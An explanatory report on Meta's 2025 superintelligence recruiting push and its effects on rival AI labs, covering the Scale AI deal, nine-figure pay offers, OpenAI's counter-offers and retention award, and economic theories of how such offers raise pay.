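# How Meta's superintelligence push affected competition among frontier AI labs

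## What Meta did in 2025 and how its effect on rivals can be judged

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, rebuilt its artificial intelligence (AI) work in the summer of 2025. It bought 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI models, and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang. It also recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with very large pay offers and raised its spending on data centres. Wang now leads Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), the AI division that makes Meta's Muse models. "Superintelligence" has no agreed definition, but companies mostly use the word for AI that would outdo humans at nearly all mental work. In this report, "Meta's push" means the hiring, deals and spending from June 2025 on.

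Rival companies raised pay, ordered chips and released models in the months after Meta's push began, but they had been doing all of that before, so Meta's influence is hard to isolate. That influence matters because it may have added to race pressure, the incentive a lab has to go faster or spend less on safety because a rival might get ahead. If it did, the push concerns more people than Meta's shareholders, and far more than it would if Meta had mainly moved staff and money between firms.

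### The frontier labs and what they compete for

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, counted five big American ones in its *State of AI Q1 2025 Highlights Report* (2025): OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Elon Musk's xAI (Grok) and Meta (whose models were then called Llama). It placed five more companies near the frontier, including China's DeepSeek and Alibaba.

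Before Meta started hiring, the frontier was getting crowded and Meta's place in it was already slipping. Artificial Analysis' *State of AI Q2 2025 Highlights Report* (2025) combines seven tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding into one score. xAI's Grok 4 led with 73, less than 500 days after xAI launched its first model, ahead of OpenAI's o3-pro (71), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (70) and DeepSeek's R1 (68). The firm also surveyed AI users, and the share who used Llama or were considering it fell from 49% in 2024 to 43% in May 2025. The two samples were small, at 270 and 591 people, so the drop alone is weak evidence, but interest in most other model families rose over the same period.

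Labs compete for researchers, computing power and training data, and for the capital that pays for them. When the journalist Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta's Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, suggested that a great model takes computing power and great researchers, Meta's technology chief Bosworth added only "great data". Meta differs most from the start-ups in its capital. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*, put Meta's advertising income at more than $40 billion a quarter. That income lets Meta fund AI work for years without a profit, while OpenAI and Anthropic have to persuade investors to fund theirs.

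These inputs also affect one another. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told Sources in *I saw Meta's new AI lab* that he wanted far more computing power per researcher than any other lab had. Palazzolo's *Zuckerberg Says His AI Will Solve ‘Simpler Things’ Than Its Rivals* describes him linking data-centre spending directly to recruitment. A researcher with more chips can run more experiments, so a rival that buys chips may be trying to keep its staff, which a count of hires alone would miss.

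### Why Meta acted

Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 to a poor reception, partly because of how it used LMArena, a public leaderboard on which people compare chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Meta had submitted a version customised to please voters, not the one it released to the public. LMArena responded that Meta should have made this clearer (Willison, 2025). The public version of Maverick, one of the two models, ranked 32nd once LMArena added it, though score differences between models were often marginal (The Decoder, 12 April 2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, later conceded in an interview summarised by The Decoder that the team had "fudged" the published results a little. He also recalled that Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved.

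According to Dow Jones' *Meta Is Delaying the Rollout of Its Flagship AI Model* (2025), Meta had planned to release Behemoth, the largest Llama 4 model, in April, then moved the release to June, and in May postponed it to the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model enough to justify a release, and senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team. OpenAI's GPT-5 was also well behind its original schedule, and Anthropic had still not released a large model it had announced the year before.

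Bosworth gave a more technical explanation a year later. A lab normally has some people improving its current model while others explore different methods for later ones. Meta had put all of that effort into Llama 3, and so had little new to draw on for Llama 4. It fell behind on reasoning, where a model works through intermediate steps before it answers, and on "mixture of experts", a design that runs only part of the network for each piece of text. This is an executive's account of his own company's mistake, but it fits the record, since Meta had no reasoning model on the market in the middle of 2025, when every leading lab had one.

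Meta's push became visible in June 2025, but its planning began about two months earlier. Witman (2026) reports in *A 44-minute call and a memo* that Zuckerberg called Wang for advice in April, shortly after the Llama 4 release. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo whose first principle was that a small number of exceptional people matters more than a large team. Zuckerberg was ready to rebuild from scratch.

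### Timeline of the push

Meta tried to buy whole companies before it settled on hiring individuals. Exact dates for those approaches are not public.

- First half of 2025: Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, which investors had valued at $32 billion in April. Sutskever turned down both the bid and a job, according to the CNBC report that OODA Loop carried.
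- Before mid-June: Meta approached Perplexity, an AI search company, about a takeover. One source told the reporters of CNBC's *Meta approached Perplexity before massive Scale AI deal* (2025) that the two sides ended the talks together, another that Perplexity walked away.
- Around the same months: Zuckerberg offered to buy Thinking Machines Lab from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, and Murati refused. So report Jin and Hagey (2025), in *Thanks for Your $1 Billion Job Offer, Mark Zuckerberg. I'm Gonna Pass*. Zuckerberg then approached more than a dozen of its roughly 50 employees, none of whom had left by 1 August. A Meta spokesman said that the company was not interested in acquiring the start-up.
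- 10 June: Fortune (2025) reported Meta's plan for a "superintelligence" lab under Wang.
- Mid-June: Meta made its $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI, and Wang moved to Meta.
- 30 June: Zuckerberg announced MSL in a memo to staff, which Fortune (2025) published in full. Wang would lead it, with the investor Nat Friedman in charge of products. Zuckerberg named eleven further hires and set the aim of reaching the frontier "in the next year or so".
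- 25 July: Zuckerberg gave Shengjia Zhao, one of the eleven, the scientific lead of the new team.
- 20 August: Wang was reorganising the division again, Fortune (2025) reported.

Zuckerberg described each of the eleven hires by their past work. Seven had built models at OpenAI: Trapit Bansal, Shuchao Bi, Huiwen Chang, Ji Lin, Hongyu Ren, Jiahui Yu and Zhao. Jack Rae and Pei Sun came from Google's Gemini effort and Joel Pobar from Anthropic. Johan Schalkwyk, a former Google engineer, had been at the voice start-up Sesame. Eight had credits on reasoning models, either OpenAI's "o" series or Gemini, and brought knowledge that Meta lacked.

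### Transfer and acceleration

A transfer is a move of people or resources from one lab to another that leaves the industry's total effort about the same. For example, if an OpenAI researcher who trains reasoning models moves to Meta to do the same work, the two firms' prospects change, but the industry still has the same number of people working on that problem.

Acceleration means that frontier capabilities arrive earlier than they would have without Meta's push. For example, a rival alarmed by Meta might raise extra money, buy chips that would not otherwise have gone into AI, and finish its next model in March instead of September.

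In practice, a hire can both move talent between labs and change the overall pace of progress. The researcher in the first example might get more done at Meta with more chips, or bring a method that Meta would have needed another year to find. Either would speed up progress slightly. The move could also slow progress if OpenAI loses months finding a replacement while the new team at Meta is still learning to work together. Knowing only that someone changed jobs isn't enough to tell which of these happened.

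Judging acceleration also requires estimating what would have happened without Meta's push, which nobody can observe. Even Meta's own spending shows the difficulty. Dow Jones reported in May 2025, before the Scale deal, that Meta planned up to $72 billion of capital expenditure that year (spending on long-lived assets, mostly data centres and chips). Meta spent $72.2 billion, according to Witman, so the push seems to have added almost nothing to what it had already planned for 2025. The push may have contributed more to the $130 billion to $145 billion that Meta expects to spend in 2026, though some of that growth would probably have come anyway.

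### Four tests for a claimed effect

No one can observe what rivals would have done without Meta's push, so any claim that Meta caused a rival's action has to rely on indirect evidence. Four questions help separate the stronger claims from the weaker ones.

1. *Did the rival's step come after Meta's?* A company cannot react to something that has not happened, so a "no" nearly always ends the matter. The exception is a rival that heard of Meta's plans early, which is possible for the spring of 2025, when Zuckerberg was already making approaches. A "yes" proves little. Almost everything the labs did in late 2025 came after June.

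2. *Did the rival give Meta as its reason?* This is the most direct evidence available, but executives choose their words for an audience. One who has lost staff may prefer to blame a rival's money rather than problems at home. Remarks to employees, who can check them against their own pay, deserve more trust than remarks to the press. Much of the reporting also relies on unnamed people, and the Perplexity and Thinking Machines episodes show that such people, or the companies themselves, can disagree about basic facts. Silence is weak evidence too, because few companies like to admit that a competitor has moved them.

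3. *Is the size plausible?* A lab that loses ten researchers might well raise pay for several hundred others. It is unlikely to build a $50 billion data centre because of them.

4. *Were other causes at work?* In 2025 there were plenty. OpenAI needed more computing power as ChatGPT's audience grew, whatever Meta did. Google was advancing quickly: in the Artificial Analysis survey the share of people using or considering Gemini went from 31% to 80% in a year. DeepSeek had released R1 in January, which Artificial Analysis' *State of AI China Q2 2025 Highlights* (2025) describes as the first reasoning model with open weights to compete with OpenAI's o1. (Open weights means that the developer publishes the trained parameters, so that anyone can download and run the model.) Reasoning models themselves pushed up the demand for chips. They produced about 78 million tokens, or word fragments, on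 Artificial Analysis' set of tests, against about 10 million for other models. And valuations were climbing. Safe Superintelligence was about a year old when investors valued it at $32 billion, and a rising valuation makes an employee's shares worth more without any decision to raise pay.

The fourth question is usually the hardest, because several causes can contribute to the same change at once. A lab may have already planned to raise pay, then done it sooner or by more because of Meta. Meta then had some effect, but public data will not show how much. Even a rival's proven reaction to Meta is not necessarily acceleration, since a bonus that keeps a researcher in the same job adds nothing to the industry's total effort.

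Timing alone rules out OpenAI's Stargate project, a plan for a large network of data centres in the United States, as a response to Meta's superintelligence push. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, presented it at the White House with President Trump on 21 January 2025, as Just Security recounts. Building had already begun in Texas. The announcement came more than two months before Llama 4's disappointing release and nearly five months before the Scale deal. Early rumours of Meta's push could not have prompted Stargate either, because Meta had not yet run into the trouble that led to the push.

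The answers to the other three questions support the same conclusion. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) gives American leadership in AI, jobs and national security as reasons for the project and does not mention Meta. OpenAI and its partner SoftBank intended to invest $500 billion over four years, including $100 billion immediately. That averages $125 billion a year, well above Meta's total capital expenditure for 2025, and would be a strange response to a hiring campaign even if the dates allowed it. OpenAI also had an obvious motive of its own, since it wanted the computing power to train and run its models.

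This shows only that Meta did not cause the January plan. Anything OpenAI added to Stargate after June 2025 has to be checked separately. Rivals may also have influenced Meta, which was entering a spending contest they had begun earlier. On the day Zuckerberg announced MSL, Goldman wrote that Microsoft and Google were already putting tens of billions of dollars into AI infrastructure and that OpenAI had its $500 billion plan.

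## Meta's offers and how rival labs fought to keep their staff

Meta's push affected rival labs most visibly in how they treated their own researchers. In June 2025 Meta was offering some people at other labs packages worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI responded by offering better terms to staff who had outside offers, reviewing pay and, in August, giving its technical staff a large award. Anthropic refused to bid for individuals. Leaders of both companies explained their decisions to staff, and much of what they wrote became public.

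### How Meta approached a researcher

Zuckerberg started with a list of people he wanted, compiled over several months. Newser's *Zuckerberg's 'List' Has Silicon Valley Buzzing*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says the typical target had a doctorate from a university such as Berkeley or Carnegie Mellon and experience at a lab such as OpenAI or Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab. *Inside Silicon Valley's 'soup wars'* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that industry insiders think fewer than 1,000 people worldwide can push the frontier forward on their own. That number is a guess, but the small pool helps explain why Meta went after rivals' staff instead of advertising jobs.

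Zuckerberg then contacted people himself. Researchers got an email or WhatsApp message that mentioned their past work and asked for a 15-minute chat, according to *Inside Mark Zuckerberg's AI hiring spree*. Dozens of people at Google alone received one, and some researchers wondered whether it really came from Zuckerberg. When researchers agreed to talk, he promised them the freedom to make risky bets and stressed the reach of Meta's products and the money he would put into infrastructure. Some recruiting reportedly took place at his homes in Lake Tahoe and Palo Alto (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg has an AI talent problem*). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, later said that Zuckerberg had delivered home-cooked soup to researchers he wanted from OpenAI. Chen adopted the idea and sends soup from a Korean restaurant to people he hopes to hire from Meta.

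Zuckerberg had recruited in this personal way before. The Information reported that he was writing to researchers at Google DeepMind in early 2024, when Meta was promising to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips by the end of that year. Altman told OpenAI's staff that Meta had been trying to hire them for a "super long time". Meta would therefore probably have hired some people from its rivals in 2025 even without its superintelligence push, but the push changed how much money it offered them.

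Some offers were "exploding" offers, the industry's term for offers that lapse if the candidate does not accept quickly. A short deadline gives the current employer less time to respond and the researcher less time to compare terms with colleagues. In late June, when OpenAI was about to give its whole staff a week off to rest, one of its leaders warned in a note quoted by Quartz that Meta would use that week to press people into deciding fast and alone. OpenAI asked staff to get in touch if Meta contacted them and reminded them that they did not have to accept on the spot.

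If an OpenAI researcher told their manager about Meta's offer, OpenAI could improve the researcher's terms, and Meta could then improve its offer. Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, told Meta's staff that OpenAI was making such counter-offers and said they were the reason more OpenAI employees had not joined Meta.

### Altman's $100 million claim

The offers became widely known on 17 June, when Altman discussed them on *Uncapped*, his brother's podcast. He said Meta had offered OpenAI employees signing bonuses as high as $100 million and even larger annual pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). He also said none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted.

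Bosworth rejected Altman's claim at a Meta staff meeting on 26 June. *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (Shibu, 2025) quotes him objecting that Altman had made it sound as if Meta did this for every recruit. Bosworth also denied that the money was a signing bonus. In leaked remarks that Siegler (2025) analysed, he said it was made up of "all these different things" and that only a few leadership roles commanded such a premium. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers whom Meta had just hired from OpenAI's Zurich office, wrote on X that the three had received no $100 million signing bonuses and called the story "fake news", though he could speak only for the three of them.

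A signing bonus and a share package of the same size can be worth very different amounts to an employee. An employer pays a signing bonus when someone joins, usually in cash, and the employee can normally keep it after leaving unless the contract requires repayment. With a multi-year share package, the employer hands over the shares in instalments, often over four years. Anyone who leaves early loses the remaining shares, and the package's value moves with the share price. Suppose Meta promised $100 million in shares in four equal yearly instalments, and its share price fell by a fifth in the first year. Someone who left at the end of that year would have shares worth $20 million, whereas they could have kept all of a $100 million cash signing bonus if the contract didn't require repayment.

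Some of Meta's offers seem to have fallen between a signing bonus and pay spread over several years. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) describes packages of up to $300 million over four years, in some cases with more than $100 million in the first year. They often included shares that vested immediately, meaning the employee owned them from the first day, which is almost as good as a cash bonus. Lutz took these figures from other outlets, so they are only a rough guide.

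Altman had reason to exaggerate Meta's offers, since he was speaking in public while his own staff were weighing them, and talk of $100 million bonuses could make an offer of $20 million look disappointing. Bosworth had reason to understate them because he was speaking to Meta employees who earned far less than the newcomers. Lutz puts median pay for a research scientist at Meta at around $400,000 a year. Even so, Bosworth conceded that Meta had offered some new hires $100 million in total compensation, according to the Wired report that *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* cites. This is more believable because it was awkward to admit to that audience. Altman was roughly right about the size of the largest packages, but no public evidence confirms signing bonuses of $100 million.

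### How Matt Deitke got Meta to double its offer

The most publicly detailed negotiation was with Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had left a doctorate at the University of Washington. Deitke had worked at the Allen Institute for AI, a research lab in Seattle, and then helped found the start-up Vercept. In the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg telephoned him and offered about $125 million in shares and cash over four years. Deitke wanted to stay with the start-up and declined, according to *TECH TALENT WOOED WITH HUGE PAY PACKAGES JUST LIKE NBA STARS* (Isaac, Tan and Metz, 2025). Zuckerberg then met him in person, and Meta raised its offer to about $250 million over four years. Deitke accepted and joined in July.

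Up to $100 million of that could come in the first year, according to Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025). If Meta paid that much then, about $150 million would remain for the other three years, or $50 million a year. A recruit could therefore receive nine figures in the first year without any signing bonus, which may be how people came to confuse first-year pay with a signing bonus.

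Deitke could refuse Meta's offer because the job at Vercept was worth keeping. Meta was bidding against Deitke's attachment to the company and the potential value of Deitke's stake in it. When Meta tried to recruit an OpenAI researcher, it also had to compete with OpenAI, which could raise its own offer. Meta might then raise its offer again, and each round would make the researcher more expensive without adding anyone to the field.

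The exact figures, including the $250 million, are uncertain because most of the coverage repeats one New York Times article, which relied on people with knowledge of the talks. Vercept's chief executive, Kiana Ehsani, confirmed the move and wrote that the "comp rumors are true", GeekWire reported, but she gave no number.

When CNBC asked Altman about such packages in August, he said companies were betting that a fairly small group of people could find the last few ideas needed for superintelligence (Fortune, 2025). Deitke's package averages $62.5 million a year, a large sum for someone so early in a career but less than a tenth of one percent of Meta's $72.2 billion capital expenditure in 2025. A researcher who made Meta's chips and data centres even slightly more productive could repay the cost. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could justify paying a great deal to keep someone.

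Vercept was not a frontier lab, so Meta did not take Deitke from a leading competitor. His case may still have affected the leading labs, because it showed their staff that Meta would double an offer after a refusal. Researchers had begun to bargain like professional athletes, taking advice from friends and advisers and playing bidders off against one another, according to a caption in The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025).

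### Alarm inside OpenAI

OpenAI's leaders were more worried than Altman had sounded on the podcast. *'I'll Fight to Keep Every One of You'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that Meta hired eight OpenAI researchers in about two weeks. On Saturday, 28 June, Chen wrote to staff on Slack that it felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". He and Altman were talking around the clock to people with offers from Meta. They were also "recalibrating" pay and looking for new ways to reward the best staff. Wired obtained the memo and published parts of it.

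Writing to OpenAI staff days after the departures, Chen gave Meta's offers as the reason for the pay review, which is unusually direct evidence that Meta influenced a rival's decision. OpenAI might have raised pay later in 2025 anyway, but the review's timing is hard to explain without Meta. Chen also called the fight with Meta a "side quest" and told staff that the real work was turning computing power into intelligence, with many more supercomputers due later that year.

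A few days later, Altman wrote to staff that Meta's behaviour was "somewhat distasteful" and claimed that the company had missed OpenAI's top people and gone "quite far down their list" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman scoffs at Mark Zuckerberg's AI recruitment drive*). His claim was partly bravado, since Meta's hires included several people behind OpenAI's reasoning models. Nusca and Sternlicht (2025), in *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for 'superintelligence' effort*, had already judged his earlier boast at least partly wrong.

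He also gave staff a financial reason to stay, saying that OpenAI's shares had much more room to rise than Meta's. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, while Meta was worth more than $1.8 trillion. For an employee's shares to double in value, all else equal, OpenAI would have to gain $300 billion and Meta six times as much. OpenAI's shares were also riskier, since it was losing money and Meta had a very profitable advertising business. Still, a start-up could compete with a much richer company by offering staff a stake in its growth instead of matching the cash.

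Altman also appealed to loyalty, writing that "Missionaries will beat mercenaries" (quoted in TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Slams Meta's Hiring Tactics as 'Distasteful'*). Chen made a similar point in December 2025, saying that Meta had approached half of his direct reports and that all of them had declined, because they believed in OpenAI's direction and its chances of being first to artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Roytburg takes this to mean that OpenAI relied more on conviction than on matching Meta's money. Conviction surely mattered, or Meta would have hired more of them. But OpenAI had raised pay for many of its technical staff by then, so we can't tell how many would have stayed for the mission alone.

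### Why a counter-offer to one person affects everyone else

Suppose that 20 engineers do similar work and each earns $1 million a year. Meta offers one of them $5 million. If the lab matches the offer, it keeps that engineer for an extra $4 million a year. But the other 19 now know that an outside offer could get them a raise, so more of them will answer when Zuckerberg writes, and some will leave. The lab could avoid that by giving all 20 the same raise, but this would cost an extra $80 million a year when only one engineer had an offer. If the lab refuses to match, it pays nothing extra at first but may lose the engineer.

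The extra pay is unfair because it may not reward greater skill. Meta may have picked the engineer for a skill that the others lack, but it may also have picked someone whose name was on a well-known paper or whom a former colleague recommended. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that if Zuckerberg throws a dart at a board and it hits your name, you should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague.

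At OpenAI, Chen promised to fight to keep everyone, but not "at the price of fairness to others". Altman wrote that any changes to pay must be fair and "not just for people who Meta happened to target". Yet Quartz reported that OpenAI was also making last-minute counter-offers to individuals.

Meta was paying some newcomers more than 100 times what a typical Meta research scientist earned. An interviewee told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that expensive outside hires can leave existing employees feeling undervalued, and that Meta might lose staff of its own as a result.

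### OpenAI's special award

OpenAI's main response came in August 2025, on the eve of GPT-5's release, when Altman announced a "special one-time award" for researchers and software engineers in applied engineering, scaling and safety (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI offers one-time payouts to retain key AI talent*). It went to about 1,000 people, roughly a third of OpenAI's full-time workforce. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout*, the top researchers would get mid-single-digit millions of dollars, and engineers would get hundreds of thousands. OpenAI would pay in quarterly instalments over two years, and recipients could choose cash, shares or a mix.

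The instalments make the award work like a retention bonus, which is paid on condition that an employee stays for a set time. If a $4 million award were paid in eight equal instalments that stopped when the researcher left, a researcher who moved to Meta after a year would give up $2 million. Meta could easily cover that with a signing bonus for the few people it wanted most. Even an award of $5 million is 2% of Deitke's reported package, although OpenAI's researchers received their awards on top of their existing pay and shares. The award was more likely to hold people with smaller offers, or with none yet.

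OpenAI chose recipients by team and job, so employees could qualify without an offer from Meta. This addressed part of the fairness problem, but it created a new divide between the technical staff who qualified and the roughly two-thirds of the company who did not.

Most OpenAI employees got nothing from the award, and the engineers who qualified received hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the often-repeated claim that every employee received a $1.5 million bonus is wrong. Paying everyone that much would have cost about $4.5 billion, given a workforce of around 3,000. People may have confused the award with OpenAI's total share-based compensation (pay in company shares or rights to them, which a company records as a cost), which averaged more than $1 million per employee in 2025. That average includes ordinary share grants, and individual amounts can differ greatly from it.

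Meta was very probably one cause of the award. Altman did not name it in the part of his message that NDTV quotes, but he said that OpenAI had been looking at pay for technical teams "given the movement in the market", and reminded staff that he had mentioned this a few weeks earlier. Chen had begun the same review in June because of Meta's offers. Recruiting by xAI may also have contributed to the award. Altman told staff that he meant to keep raising pay as OpenAI did better, so Meta may have brought forward a raise that the company's growth would eventually have produced.

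### The end of the vesting cliff

Meta's part in OpenAI's next change, which concerned its vesting cliff, is much less clear. A vesting cliff is the time a new employee must stay before any promised shares become theirs, usually a year at start-ups. Under a typical four-year grant, an employee gets a quarter of the shares after 12 months and none if they leave before then.

OpenAI told its staff in December 2025 that it was abolishing its vesting cliff, the period new employees must work before they receive any shares. Fidji Simo, who runs its applications business, said the change should encourage new employees to take risks, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) reports. With a cliff, someone who tries an ambitious project and loses the job in the fifth month receives no shares.

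Walker (2025), who studies start-up pay at the equity-management company Carta, gives a reason more closely tied to competition. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* argues that OpenAI now fears missing out on a good recruit more than it fears someone leaving after six months with a lot of money. The title is slightly out of date, because OpenAI had already shortened its cliff to six months.

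OpenAI had cut its vesting restriction for new hires from 12 months to six in April 2025, when Zuckerberg was only beginning to plan his new team, so Meta's later offers cannot explain that cut. The December decision to end the restriction continued OpenAI's earlier effort to attract people. Meta may have contributed to the December decision, since by then it was one of several rich companies competing for the same recruits. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) attributes the change to this wider competition and also lists Anthropic, Google and Microsoft among the rivals.

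The change also does little to protect OpenAI from poaching. A vesting cliff gives new staff a reason to stay, and without one they lose less by leaving early. Removing it does help OpenAI recruit, including from Meta.

xAI made a similar change to its own vesting terms in the summer of 2025. It could have been reacting to Meta's hiring, or to OpenAI, which had shortened its cliff that spring.

### Apple, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

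The fairness problem was especially severe at Apple. Meta hired Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on the large AI models behind its products, for about $200 million over several years. Apple's pay scale allowed that much only for Tim Cook, its chief executive. To match the offer, Apple would have had to pay the head of one research team more than nearly all of its senior executives.

Meta also targeted Google DeepMind, which began from a stronger position than OpenAI. DeepMind had kept 78% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 80% at Anthropic, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million*).

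Anthropic took the firmest public position. In a podcast interview on 30 July 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei said he had told staff on Slack that the company would not abandon its principles on pay "to respond individually to these offers". Anthropic assigns each new employee to a level and does not negotiate it, so a researcher with an offer from Meta would get no special raise. Amodei said that Meta had tried to recruit Anthropic's staff, but that far fewer people had joined Meta from Anthropic than from other companies, and that some had refused even to talk to Zuckerberg. He thought the episode had brought the company together.

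Amodei ruled out special deals for people with offers, but his argument was compatible with raising pay for a whole level at once. Anthropic could therefore keep its promise and still spend more on salaries because of Meta.

Most of the two years covered by Anthropic's high retention rate came before Meta's push, so the rate mainly reflects how people already felt about working there and doesn't show that refusing to match offers works. That goodwill may be why Anthropic could risk refusing. OpenAI was already losing a larger share of its recent hires, so refusing would have been riskier for it.

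## Whether Meta raised researcher pay across the industry

Meta made its largest offers to a small group of researchers, but within about two months OpenAI had promised extra money to roughly 1,000 people, most of whom Zuckerberg had probably never contacted. Economists can explain how pay spreads like this, but it is harder to show that Meta's offers raised pay much beyond OpenAI. AI researchers' pay was already rising before June 2025, and much of it comes as shares in companies whose valuations multiplied in the same months as Meta's offers.

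### How an offer to one person raises someone else's pay

Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) why a few people in some fields earn far more than others who are almost as good. This happens when one person's work can serve an enormous market at little extra cost and several lesser talents cannot replace one great one, as in recorded music. AI research is similar because a lab can apply one good idea to all of its computing. A method that makes training 2% more efficient saves $2 million for a lab that spends $100 million on computing, and $200 million for a lab that spends $10 billion. Top researchers therefore become more valuable to every lab as computing budgets grow, and some of the rise in their pay would have come without bidding from Meta.

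Employers still need a reason to raise pay, and an outside offer gives them one. In *Equilibrium Wage Dispersion with Worker and Employer Heterogeneity* (2002), Fabien Postel-Vinay and Jean-Marc Robin modelled this as a bidding contest between the current employer and the outsider that lasts until one drops out. The worker ends up with whichever employer values them more, on terms about as good as the best the losing bidder could have offered.

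A hypothetical researcher earns $1 million a year at OpenAI, and her work is worth $4 million a year to the company. A start-up that values her work at $2 million a year makes her an offer. OpenAI can match anything the start-up is willing to pay, so she stays and her pay doubles to $2 million. Then Meta, which values her work at $3 million, makes an offer. She stays again, and her pay rises to $3 million. If Meta had valued her work at $10 million instead, she would have left for slightly more than the $4 million OpenAI was willing to pay.

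If the researcher stays at OpenAI, Meta has still raised her pay by $1 million a year, at the expense of OpenAI's shareholders. A count of Meta's hires would miss this effect.

When Meta makes an offer to an OpenAI researcher, her colleagues can benefit without receiving offers themselves. If they do similar work, OpenAI can guess that Meta would want them too and may raise their pay before they start looking. If it waits, someone who has already interviewed and met a new team may leave even if OpenAI matches the money. Colleagues also compare their pay with hers, which is the fairness problem that Altman and Chen wrote to staff about.

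New recruits may also ask for more. They tend to know the headline pay figures better than the conditions attached. According to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, Meta's share grants typically depended on performance and could take longer than the usual four years to vest. Meta spokesman Andy Stone complained that people had "misrepresented" the company's packages "all over the place". Even an exaggerated figure can raise pay if candidates believe it and employers can't disprove it.

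Other forces hold pay down. Edward Lazear pointed out in *Raids and Offer Matching* (1986) that the current employer has watched the employee work and so knows more than the raider. It will match an offer for someone worth keeping and let the others go, so the raider tends to overpay for the people it wins, unless it can put them to better use. Altman made roughly this argument when he told staff that Meta had gone far down its list. Fear of overpaying should discourage raids, but less so where outsiders can judge a person's work, and Zuckerberg mostly picked people with credits on well-known papers and models.

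Postel-Vinay and Robin's model also includes an effect that can lower starting pay for new recruits. They may accept less at first to join a lab that rivals often hire from, because the job leads to raises later. Theory therefore shows how a few offers could raise pay generally, but doesn't guarantee that they did.

### Pay before Meta's push

DeepMind's staff costs were about $345,000 per employee in 2014, the year Google bought it, according to a New York Times estimate in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Top pay in the field had reached $500,000 by 2017. Around 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, packages for top-level software engineers passed $700,000. These figures mix an average with the pay of a few individuals, so they don't show how fast pay grew, but it was clearly rising.

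By then, OpenAI was offering much more to the researchers it wanted most. Victor's *OpenAI’s New Weapon in Talent War With Google* describes recruiters offering Google researchers packages of $10 million in 2023. The recruiters urged them to join while OpenAI was still granting shares at a $27 billion valuation, before a share sale that would value it at more than $80 billion. If the whole package came in shares, it would soon have been worth about $30 million. At OpenAI's October 2025 valuation of $500 billion, it would have been worth about $185 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. That is close to what Meta reportedly paid Apple's Ruoming Pang, but OpenAI made its offer well before Meta's push.

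Rising valuations therefore let the start-ups pay enormous sums without promising them in advance. They also make any later pay figure that includes shares difficult to interpret.

### OpenAI's $1.5 million average

OpenAI's share-based compensation averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*. That comes to about $6 billion for a workforce of roughly 4,000. The Journal put the average at about 34 times that of 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public, and reported that Zuckerberg's offers had put labs such as OpenAI under pressure to raise pay.

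OpenAI's stock compensation was also unusually high relative to its revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts it at 46.2% of revenue, compared with 32.6% for the data company Palantir, 14.6% for Google and 5.9% for Facebook before they went public. These comparisons show that OpenAI pays generously, but not when it started doing so.

OpenAI's share pay grew fastest before Meta's push, which makes Meta a less likely explanation for the increase. It grew more than fivefold in 2024, to $4.4 billion, or 119% of revenue, The Information reported. In 2025, the year of Meta's push, it rose 36%, to $6 billion. Revenue more than tripled that year, from $3.7 billion to $13.07 billion, according to the audited accounts described in Zitron (2026), *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Share pay therefore fell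 to less than half of revenue.

The $6 billion was also a forecast, based on data OpenAI gave investors over the summer of 2025. The Information had reported a nearly identical forecast, 45% of revenue, when OpenAI had only just signalled that it would raise pay after Meta hired away some of its researchers. That report treated the raises as something that could push the cost higher. The $6 billion later cited as the cost of the talent war may therefore leave out most of the increase Meta caused.

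OpenAI's actual stock-based pay may well have exceeded the forecast. The company's operating loss for 2025 was $20.9 billion. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the loss was about $8 billion without stock-based pay, Microsoft computing credits and other non-cash items. The two measures of loss may not match exactly, but the difference suggests non-cash costs of about $13 billion. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of that went to staff.

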